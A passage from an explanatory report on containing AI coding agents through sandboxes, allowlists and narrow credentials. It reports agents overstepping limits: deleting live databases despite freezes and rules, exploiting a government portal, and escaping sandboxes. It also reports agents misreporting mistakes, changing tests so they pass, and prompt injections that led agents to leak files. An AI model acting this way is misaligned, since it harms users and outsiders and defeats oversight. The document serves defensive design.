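The firm's own accounts understate the loss in another way, because the firm can pay only $1 million of the $5 million and customers and other outsiders bear the rest. If the firm counted only its own money, it would put the average loss from the rare mistake at $10 per action. This is a practical reason to count harm to outsiders separately.

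In practice, designers do not know these probabilities. To be 95% confident that a loss happens less than once in 100,000 actions, a firm would need to observe roughly 300,000 comparable actions without a loss. The firm can much more easily find out in advance how much an agent could spend or delete. A $10,000 spending limit that always held would cut the average cost of the rare mistake from $50 to $0.10 per action, even if the agent made the mistake just as often.

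### What 290 public reports show

The 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied give some idea of what agents damage and how much of it people recover. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most (205) came from issue pages on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users report faults. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

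Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 involved a demonstrated attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The impact figures come from the 207 reports in the first two groups. The researchers worked out their labels by hand on 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output.

Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved unrecoverable losses (23% total and 17% partial, such as work the user had not yet committed to git). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups, and 31% were easy to repair.

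The harm reached outside the project folder in 42% of reports. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14%, and secrets such as passwords and access keys in 13%. Protecting only the project folder would therefore miss much of what agents damage. Most of the harm outside the folder was to the user's own computer, so the 42% does not measure harm to other people.

Overwriting accounted for 44% of these cases, deletion for 39%, and leaked secrets for 17%. A safeguard that checks only for deletions would therefore miss most of them. Relying on the agent to report its own mistakes would not work well either, because where its reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

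These percentages describe only the incidents people chose to publish. Someone who restores a file with one command has little reason to write about it, so 40% probably overstates how often mistakes are permanent. Leaks are probably underreported because victims often don't notice them. In the 8% of cases where the affected user never found out, security researchers reported the incident. The study also has no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so its 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex cannot show which product is safer. Those numbers also depend on how many people use each product and where they complain.

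### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds and runs applications from written requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to live systems. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to an article from The Register archived in the AI Incident Database as *Report 5578* (2025).

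The agent then wrote that it had destroyed months of work and that a rollback would not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

The action seemed to belong in R4 but was recoverable because the service had kept earlier versions. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he later learned. A person setting up an agent should find out what the service can restore, and test it, before anything goes wrong, rather than rely on the agent's opinion after an accident.

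Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode for planning without changing anything. Of these, the separation does the most to prevent the largest losses, because an agent that can reach only the development database cannot delete the live one, even if it ignores a freeze.

### A breached government portal

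The second case involved far less data loss but affected an organisation with no connection to the task. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then used a flaw in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, to run instructions on the server without an account.

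The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

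In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the access happened during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products.

Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the breach very late. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not notice the email for almost 36 hours.

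The incident did little direct damage, since someone could delete the test file. But nobody can take back what the agent read, so that harm belongs in R4, and the ability to run instructions on a government server could have led to far more harm. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Services Australia had never agreed to the experiment and had no prompt it could refuse. A designer who ranked harms only by the value of lost data would have put this one near the bottom.

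### Which protections aim only at catastrophe

Some protections cover only the worst actions. Anthropic's check on critical paths, for example, applies when Claude Code detects a command that would delete the root of the file system, a top-level system folder, the home directory, or the folder the agent is working in. No stored rule can approve such a command, and Claude Code prompts the user for approval even in bypass mode. If nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes in auto or bypass mode, Claude Code refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts in a session, it refuses further such commands immediately.

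The check covers the two standard Unix deletion commands but can miss some forms of them, and other programs can delete the same folders, so Anthropic also recommends a sandbox. Since version 2.1.311, a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously" can turn the prompt off in bypass mode.

Codex's automatic reviewer also treats the worst actions separately. Under the policy OpenAI describes, it denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no rule forbids them. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows.

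The reviewer does not look at commands that stay inside the sandbox, so an agent can overwrite a day's uncommitted work in the project folder. Codex limits the damage by making git's stored history read-only in its sandbox by default, so versions the user has already committed survive. It also recommends read-only mode when it starts in a folder without version control. This is a simple way to sort by reversibility, because it gives the agent more freedom where the user can recover earlier versions.

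Claude Code's auto mode is meant to catch smaller harms too. By default, it blocks large actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to live systems. It also blocks discarding a programmer's stashed git changes, deleting files from a shared temporary folder by pattern, and putting internal file paths in a public post. Many of the rules depend on who has a stake in the object. The agent may delete jobs it started earlier in the session but may not irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session.

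Checks on a few catastrophic commands, such as deleting a home directory or a system folder, would not have stopped the main incidents described so far. The branch deletion was an ordinary git command, the deleted backup with the only copy of the credentials was one of five files, and Replit's agent damaged a database.

### Guarding only against catastrophe

The best argument for guarding only against catastrophe is that reviewers' attention costs money and, judging by the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, runs out. The most informative prompt Hossain and colleagues tested took 33 seconds to answer, which costs about $0.55 at $60 an hour. The invented firm's wrong orders cost an average of $0.10, less than a fifth as much, so even a perfect reviewer would cost the firm more than the mistakes do.

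The calculation is very different for the rare mistake. If only one action in 100 could cause the $5 million loss, each of those actions carries an average loss of $5,000. A reviewer who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the testers' overall refusal rate, would still save an average of $680 on each.

But small harms add up. The firm's agent makes 50 wrong orders a year, which costs $1,000, so a company with 1,000 such agents loses $1 million a year. Small mistakes can also grow if nobody notices them. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that made a program's tests pass by changing the tests instead of fixing the fault. Such an edit is easy to undo the same day, but once the company has shipped the program to customers, undoing it no longer repairs the harm.

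A minor change can also remove the protection against major damage. In another of the reports, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so it could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The most serious objection is that harmless-looking steps can combine into a large harm, as they did in Hossain and colleagues' invoice case. To guard against such sequences, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data in that session, unless every destination is on an approved list.

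Researchers applied several rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 29 runs where a prompt injection had succeeded, they could identify the action that served the attacker. They then counted how often each rule would have made the agent stop and ask for permission.

| Rule | Attack actions it would have asked about (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
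|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about anything that makes a change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Ask according to class, and treat sending after reading as irreversible | 29 | 1,904 |

The high-severity rule does save attention. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, 312 would have needed no approval under this rule, compared with 119 under the rule that considers what the agent read earlier. But the high-severity rule missed 20 of the 29 attack actions. It caught all six in the banking tasks, where the harmful step was severe in itself, and none of the 14 in a workplace chat system.

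The third rule caught 11 extra cases only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way of sending data out. If a web visit counts as ordinary reading, the number of cases caught falls back to 18. The 29 runs are also a selected group, because they exclude another 18 successful attacks in which the researchers could not identify the harmful action.

On this evidence, it makes sense to reserve human review for actions that could cause a large or irreversible loss, or harm outsiders. Other actions still need safeguards, but narrow rights, spending limits and a tested way of undoing changes can contain small harms without asking anyone. Harm can build up from steps that are each permitted, and the last step may look like ordinary work, so the harness also needs a record of what the agent has already read.

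## Limiting what the agent can reach with a sandbox

A sandbox can contain an agent's mistakes without anyone having to judge each action, because it blocks any command that would cross its boundary, regardless of the reason for it.

### How the operating system stops a write

To change a file, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally allows the change if the account that started the program has the necessary right. A sandbox adds a second check at the same point.

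One agent, mentioned earlier, tried to delete a file named with a single tilde and deleted the home directory. In a sandbox that allows writing only in the project folder, the same mistake would go as follows:

1. The harness starts the shell with the sandbox's restrictions already in force.
2. The shell replaces the tilde with the path of the home directory and starts the deletion program, which inherits the restrictions.
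3. The program asks the kernel to remove a file.
4. The account may delete that file, but the sandbox does not allow writing there, so the kernel returns an error.
5. The program reports the failure, and the harness passes the report to the model.

The outcome depends on the path and the kind of access. A Python script that tried to delete the same files would need the same kernel permission and fail too, even though a rule that looks for deletion commands would miss it. But if the project folder is inside the home directory, the command could still empty that folder, because the sandbox allows writes to it.

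*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) documents a sandboxing mechanism in the Linux kernel. A program first lists the kinds of action it wants to restrict, such as writing files or opening network connections. Landlock then denies everything on the list unless a rule allows it. In Salaün's example, a rule allows reading and running files under one system folder, but no rule allows writing, so the program cannot write anywhere. Once the program applies the rules to itself, they also bind every process it starts afterwards. Nothing can remove them, though a process can add more restrictions. Older kernels support fewer kinds of restriction, and the recommended code skips the missing ones, so the same program can have weaker protection on an older kernel.

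*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first version that tried to block network access by changing settings, without enforcing the block. It set the variables that many programs use to find the network to a dead address, and it placed dummy versions of remote-login programs where they would be found before the real ones. This stopped much ordinary traffic, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection, so Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, calls the block "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses firewall rules to block that account's outgoing traffic. Setting it up requires administrator rights, which the first version was designed to avoid.

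### What each kind of boundary costs

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a built-in framework that restricts a process according to a profile. On Linux, both use bubblewrap. Arch Linux's *bwrap* explains that bubblewrap starts a command with an empty view of the file system, and the calling program then adds the folders it chooses. bubblewrap's *README.md* warns that the protection depends entirely on those choices. Two products can therefore use the same tool and protect very different things. Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which system calls a process can make.

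A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and network, usually with its own set of installed software. It still shares the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. gVisor adds a layer between the container and the kernel that intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete second operating system, with its own kernel, on hardware that a program called a hypervisor simulates or divides up.

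The performance figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

| Boundary | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Very low overhead, but some tools fail inside | The host's kernel, and whatever files and connections the settings allow |
| Container | Low overhead, plus the work of maintaining it | The host's kernel, and any folders shared with the container |
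| Container with gVisor | Almost nothing for pure computation; simple system calls take about twice as long; constant opening and closing of files can be 10 to 200 times slower | gVisor's own code, limited access to the host's kernel, and shared folders |
| Virtual machine | High overhead, although the lightweight system Firecracker starts one in under 125 milliseconds | The hypervisor, the code that simulates devices, and shared folders |

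gVisor's penalty matters for software projects because building a program often means opening thousands of small files. Anthropic also cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, since its security depends on the hypervisor and the simulated devices.

In most of the accidents described so far, an agent deleted or overwrote something its account could reach, which required no kernel flaw. The boundary with the lowest overhead in the table would have prevented this wherever the object lay outside the allowed folders. The stronger boundaries are worth their overhead when an agent runs code from strangers or when several customers share a machine. Capable models are another reason to use them. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, even though nobody had asked them to escape.

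A sandbox restricts only the processes inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, the web tools, hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) or local MCP servers (add-on programs that connect the agent to tools and services). For this reason, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* calls the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions to an entire process.

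### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any private file it can read. An agent that can write anywhere can get around a network limit by changing a file that an unrestricted program will later run, such as the shell startup file, which runs whenever the user opens a new terminal window.

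Some of these files are inside the project folder, where the agent needs to write. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from changing its own settings, the shell's startup files, and git's configuration and hooks. Users cannot exempt individual files and can remove the protection only by turning off all file isolation. The sandbox runtime has a similar list of protected files, but on Linux it builds the list only once, at launch. Files of the same kind in a project that the agent downloads or creates during the session can therefore be unprotected, so Anthropic advises users to review them after an unattended run.

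Limits on reading are much looser. By default, sandboxed commands in both Claude Code and Codex can read almost everything the user can, including files that hold passwords and access keys. Ordinary tools read settings from all over the computer, so this default prevents many failures, but it leaves the network limit as the main barrier against a leak. Both products let users block specific paths. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows a Codex profile that makes a project writable but denies access to every file in it whose name ends in ".env", where programmers often keep secrets.

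### How an egress allowlist works

The simplest limit is to cut the agent off from the network entirely, but then the agent cannot download a software library or look at an online service. An egress allowlist lets the agent connect only to named destinations. A sandbox usually enforces the list through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the programs inside.

In Claude Code on Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the real network. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. When a command needs to download a library, it sends the proxy the site's name, which the proxy checks against the lists of allowed and forbidden domains. If the name is allowed, the proxy looks up its IP address and connects unless the address belongs to the user's own machine, since a public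 name could otherwise lead to a private service there.

A tool that cannot use the proxy, such as most database drivers, fails even when its destination is on the list. This is inconvenient, but Wiesen's first version differed in that it would have let such a tool connect freely.

Claude Code's domain allowlist starts empty, and in Manual mode the user decides whether to allow a new domain when a command first needs it. In auto mode, the model attaches a list of the hosts it needs to each command, the automatic reviewer reviews the command and hosts together, and approval applies only to that command. In bypass mode, connections to unlisted hosts go through unless the user or an administrator has made the list strict. Someone who combines bypass mode with the built-in sandbox may therefore wrongly believe that the allowlist is limiting the agent.

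The proxy normally checks only the destination name the program gives it. It does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot distinguish uploads from downloads, and Anthropic warns that some techniques can disguise the real destination behind an allowed name. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic closes much of this gap, but everything inside the sandbox must then trust its certificates. Codex also has a weakness in that a name's address can change between the check and the connection. OpenAI says its check on numerical addresses reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and advises a second control at a lower level of the network where the risk matters.

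OpenAI (2026) describes the allowlist it applies to its staff's use of Codex. The policy permits expected destinations, forbids some others (including a public text-sharing site) and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex may search the web only through an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces its exposure to instructions planted on live pages.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. The first, the chat product claude.ai, runs code in temporary gVisor containers whose files are deleted when the session ends. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so the user doesn't have to judge whether commands are safe. Most of the security work before launch was the traditional work of protecting Anthropic's own systems and isolating customers from each other.

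Claude Code works on a programmer's own machine, where an operating-system sandbox now supplements the approval prompts. Anthropic measured an 84% fall in prompts in its internal use, so a session that once produced 50 would now produce about eight. Anthropic did not report whether accidents fell as well. The drop in prompts is still a strong argument for a sandbox, because a person can consider eight prompts far more carefully than 50.

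Claude Code users can still allow exceptions to the sandbox. A process outside the sandbox determines whether to restrict each command, and an injected instruction or a tired user's approval can cause it to run a command without restrictions.

Claude Cowork, the product for office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has selected and Claude's settings folder on the computer. The user can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. In the first version, the program that runs the agent also ran inside the virtual machine, so no component outside had the authority to grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved that program out and kept running code inside, and it considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits what the code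 can reach. It also moved out local MCP servers, which now run like any other software on the user's computer, and administrators decide which ones to permit.

Anthropic concludes from these products that isolation should be stronger when users are less able to oversee the agent. If users cannot judge requests for exceptions to the boundary, it must allow none. If they can, a lighter boundary with exceptions saves them a good deal of trouble.

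The rule is sound for people who cannot read commands, but it is too lenient for those who can. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that understanding a command does little to protect users who barely look at it. A programmer who runs several agents at once, or leaves one working overnight, can oversee them about as well as a Cowork user can and should have an equally strict boundary.

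### The defaults in Codex and Claude Code

Many users never change the settings, so their protection depends on the defaults. The table compares Claude Code with Codex's default mode, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | Off |
| Sandboxed commands can read | Nearly everything the account can | Nearly everything the account can |
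| They can write to | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added |
| Network | Off | Closed until someone or something approves a domain |
| Read-only inside the project | All of git's records, and Codex's own settings | Git's configuration and hooks, Claude Code's settings, and shell startup files |

The last row shows a tradeoff. An agent in Claude Code's sandbox can commit to git without asking, but it could also damage the project's local history. Codex protects that history but requires approval for each commit.

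Codex's cloud version starts each task with a setup phase, which has network access and installs the software the project needs. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This suits programming well because much of the network access a project needs comes at the beginning, before the agent has read anything that might contain hostile instructions.

Sandboxing varies just as widely among other products. Zhong and colleagues compared six and found that only Codex and Cursor turned a sandbox on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot offered an optional sandbox, and OpenCode had none.

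If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. An organisation that depends on the sandbox has to enable a setting that makes the program exit instead. Anthropic suggests testing the boundary by asking Claude to do something the sandbox should block, such as creating a file in the home directory. A command that the user types directly at Claude Code's prompt is not a reliable test, because such commands usually run outside the sandbox.

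### Two failures that Anthropic published

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several weaknesses in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. A project can contain settings for Claude Code, including hooks. In the most direct case, the program read these settings at startup, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's commands could run when a programmer opened the stranger's project just to review it. Anthropic now delays reading and running such settings until the user has accepted the folder. It advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

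The second failure occurred in Cowork, even though the virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so the service's domain was on the allowlist. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files from the user's folder to the attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on the allowlist.

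Anthropic concluded that putting a domain on the allowlist grants every function that anyone can reach there. Its staff had thought of the list as a set of places Claude could talk to, but the entry for Anthropic's own service also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Similarly, an agent may need a code-sharing site only for downloads, but the site also accepts uploads from anyone with an account. A person reviewing an allowlist should check who could receive data through each entry.

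Anthropic could not remove the domain, so it narrowed what the agent could do there. A new proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued for that session. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. The cloud version of Claude Code uses a similar proxy for git, which can check that the agent is sending changes only to its assigned branch. In the branch incident from Anthropic's log, such a check would probably have protected the colleagues' branches, even though the git server was a legitimate destination.

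Both failures were in Anthropic's own code. The established components underneath (the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp) did not fail, which is a good reason to build as little of a sandbox as possible from scratch and to focus testing on the new parts.

### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to companies, their security teams asked why this software could not monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the security software, which could detect only a single process on the host.

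Anthropic lets administrators export event records and examine them later, but says this is not the same as live monitoring. An operating-system sandbox is easier to monitor because its processes run on the host, where other software can observe them. Even there, an alert may show that Codex started an unusual program but not why. OpenAI's security staff therefore combine such alerts with Codex's own logs of the user's request, the approvals, the tool results and the proxy's decisions. A company that chooses a virtual machine should set up similar logs before it deploys the agent, because it will have little other evidence after an incident.

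### When the sandbox blocks legitimate work

Zhong and colleagues attribute 41 of their 290 reports at least partly to sandboxes that did not fit the work. Some blocked a project's tests, its build or its access to the graphics processor. Harnesses then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and the repeated offers led users to disable the sandbox altogether. Part of the difficulty is that bubblewrap's list of visible folders is fixed when a command starts, and Landlock can only add restrictions to a running process. If a command turns out to need one more folder, someone has to change the settings and run it again.

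Claude Code has the same problem with several common tools. The container tool Docker does not work inside its sandbox, and on a Mac neither does git over SSH, a remote-login protocol. When a command fails, Claude can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The user decides whether to allow this in Manual mode, and the automatic reviewer decides in auto mode. In bypass mode, the command reruns without any check by default.

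A stored rule that allows a command also allows it to run outside the sandbox. A user may have clicked "don't ask again" for a language interpreter months before turning on the sandbox, and may now believe the sandbox contains everything. If an interpreter command fails in the sandbox, its retry can run outside with the account's full rights and no prompt. Users can turn off retries completely, and those with many old rules should consider doing so.

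The settings recommended in *Claude Code Sandbox* (Hartherz, 2026) open every Unix socket on the machine so that Claude can run tests, a small example of the pressure to loosen the boundary. Local programs communicate through these sockets, and some of those programs have far more power than the agent. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket amounts to access to the whole computer. Hartherz considers the risk acceptable because Claude would otherwise run without the sandbox more often. That may be right on a machine where no powerful program is listening on a socket, but it depends on what each programmer has installed.

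Opening one more folder or domain is usually safer than exempting a program from the sandbox, because an exempt program can do everything the user can. An administrator can find most of the missing permissions by trying the team's ordinary tasks before introducing the sandbox, while there is still time to grant them narrowly.

### What lies inside the boundary

If a sandbox allows an agent to edit a folder, it also allows the agent to damage that folder. The project is the most exposed, because the agent has to be able to edit it. Zhong and colleagues include reports of agents that deleted project files or leaked credentials from inside a working sandbox. If the task only requires reading, the user can share the folder as read-only. For other tasks, an overlay file system can keep the agent's changes in a separate layer until someone has reviewed them.

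Files the agent writes in the sandbox can also cause harm later, outside it. When the user runs the finished program from an ordinary terminal, it has the user's full rights rather than the agent's restricted ones.

The sandbox also does not control what happens at the other end of an allowed connection. Suppose the programmer who wanted to clean up old branches had used a sandbox with the git server on the allowlist. The kernel would have restricted the agent's file access and the proxy would have confirmed that the server was approved, but the server would still have deleted the colleagues' branches if the agent could use the programmer's login.

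## Limiting what the agent can do through accounts and credentials

A sandbox on the user's machine cannot stop a remote service from carrying out a deletion that the agent requests. The request carries a credential, usually a token, a long string of characters that the service issued earlier in place of a password. The service looks up the account and rights attached to the token and carries out the deletion if those rights allow it.

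Most tokens work for anyone who presents them. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such a token does not prove who is using it, so the service handles the agent's request as it would the user's own. A network limit can keep the agent away from a service, but not if the task requires that service. In that case, the possible damage depends on the token's scope, meaning the operations it allows and the objects it covers. Many companies keep their live databases, customer records and shared code on such services, so an agent confined to one folder of a laptop can still do its worst damage on those services.

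### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live production database these firms relied on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the company's founder, describes how an agent deleted the company's production data. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. With a single request, the agent deleted the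 production volume in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own rules both prohibited destructive commands.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway took two days to recover the data, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

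Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Before the recovery, Crane wrote that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, describes tokens that cover only one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab says that the token in this case covered the whole account, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

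A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one limited to production might not have, because these limits restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. If the domains Crane wanted to change belonged to production, the token also needed to be stored where an agent working on staging could not find it.

Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since given both the same delay.

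### Reducing what the agent's credentials can do

Limiting an agent's access starts with listing every credential it could find, including those nobody meant to give it. According to NIST, keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Default sandboxes let the agent read most of the account, so the search has to go beyond the project folder. For each credential, the list should include what it gives access to, when it expires and the most destructive request it would allow.

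The owner should then remove whatever the task does not need. This includes revoking unneeded tokens at the service as well as deleting the files that hold them, because a copy may survive in a log. Some credentials that the task needs can still stay out of the agent's reach. Claude Cowork keeps the user's logins in the host computer's keychain and gives its virtual machine a token with reduced rights for the session. According to Anthropic, revoking that token leaves the user's own login intact.

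The remaining tokens should cover only the operations and objects the task needs, and expire soon after it ends. Early expiry mainly helps against theft, because a token found in a log a month later will no longer work. It does little to prevent mistakes, since even a ten-minute token would have given the PocketOS agent more than enough time to delete the volume. NIST also mentions DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it, but this does not restrain an agent that can use both the token and the key.

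Test and production systems need separate credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent working in it could reach a token that gave access to everything. An administrator can check the separation by using the agent's credentials to request something harmless from production, such as the name of a database, and confirming that the service refuses.

Backups should be controlled by a credential that neither the agent nor the production system holds. Crane complained that one deletion destroyed both a Railway volume and its backups. Keeping backups in a second account avoids this if the production system can add copies there but cannot change or delete old ones.

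### The GitHub example

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how much more access an ordinary token can grant than a task needs. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub through an MCP server and gives it a classic personal access token with the scope "repo". The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (a project's code and history) that the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user can access 50 repositories, the token allows up to 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task needs two of them.

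An attacker can exploit any access the agent has beyond what its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. A fine-grained GitHub token with read access to a single repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. Anyone who has to make a new token each time will be tempted to make one that covers everything. To avoid this, an app registered with GitHub can automatically issue tokens that last an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions.

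Parkinson and colleagues propose to go further with "elastic" least privilege. The agent starts with a small set of rights and can borrow others, within limits its owner has set, from a separate program that issues the credentials. Each loan has a time limit and uses up a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is

1/(1 − φ) × Σ h·w,

where the sum covers all borrowed rights. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes repeated requests. The fraction φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination of three things: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. With one of the three, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuing program always refuses the third.

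Suppose the agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted input, and must fix a build in a public repository. Read access uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Read and write access together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute, or 14 after the increase for a repeated request. An agent that holds read access for six minutes and then both rights for six more uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Holding both rights for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

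In the paper's simulated attack, a hidden instruction makes the agent borrow read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it. The agent never publishes their contents, because a fixed ban blocks publishing once a session combines untrusted input with sensitive data. The ban still applies after the read access expires, since the agent may still have the code in its context.

The simulation illustrates the design but does not test it on real agents. Models may ignore the prices. The paper cites an earlier test with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time. The guarantees also assume that the agent can act only through the issuing program. The scheme does not cover a forgotten token on the disk, like the one at PocketOS, so the list of credentials is still necessary.

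### Least privilege at five levels

A token's scope is usually fixed when someone creates it, before anyone knows what the agent will try to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues for deciding at each tool call whether to allow it. The decision would depend on whom the agent is acting for, the operation, its target and arguments, and the rights the agent received for the task. For the GitHub summary, this approach sets limits at five levels.

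| Level | What to limit | For the issue summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent has | Two for reading issues, none for writing |
| Call | When it can use them | Only during this task, with a check on every call |
| Argument | Which values it can supply | Only the name of this repository |
| Data | What it can read and where that can go | No private code, and nothing from private sources in public posts |
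| Delegation | What it can pass on to another agent | Read access to these issues, until the task ends |

Tokens can enforce only some of the limits an agent needs. A fine-grained GitHub token can restrict which operations the agent performs and on which repository, but a read-only token can't control where the agent sends the contents of a document it was allowed to read. The harness has to enforce the remaining limits with rules on individual tool calls.

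### How rights combine across agents

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, often called a sub-agent. The easiest way to give the sub-agent access is to pass on the first agent's own token, but this gives the sub-agent every right the first agent has. It is safer to require that rights shrink at each step. For example, a travel-booking agent that can spend $2,000 might give a sub-agent a token for booking one hotel at up to $300. Ten such tokens could still allow $3,000 of spending, so the payment service also needs to enforce the $2,000 limit across all of them.

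Agents can also combine rights without delegating anything. For example, a support agent might read customers' emails and write tickets, while a coding agent reads the tickets and can change live software. Neither agent's rights look alarming for its job, but together they let a stranger's email influence the live software. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, adds the case of an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately misses both problems.

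Parisel proposes a way to find such pairs. It starts with the distance between two resources in the company's hierarchy:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

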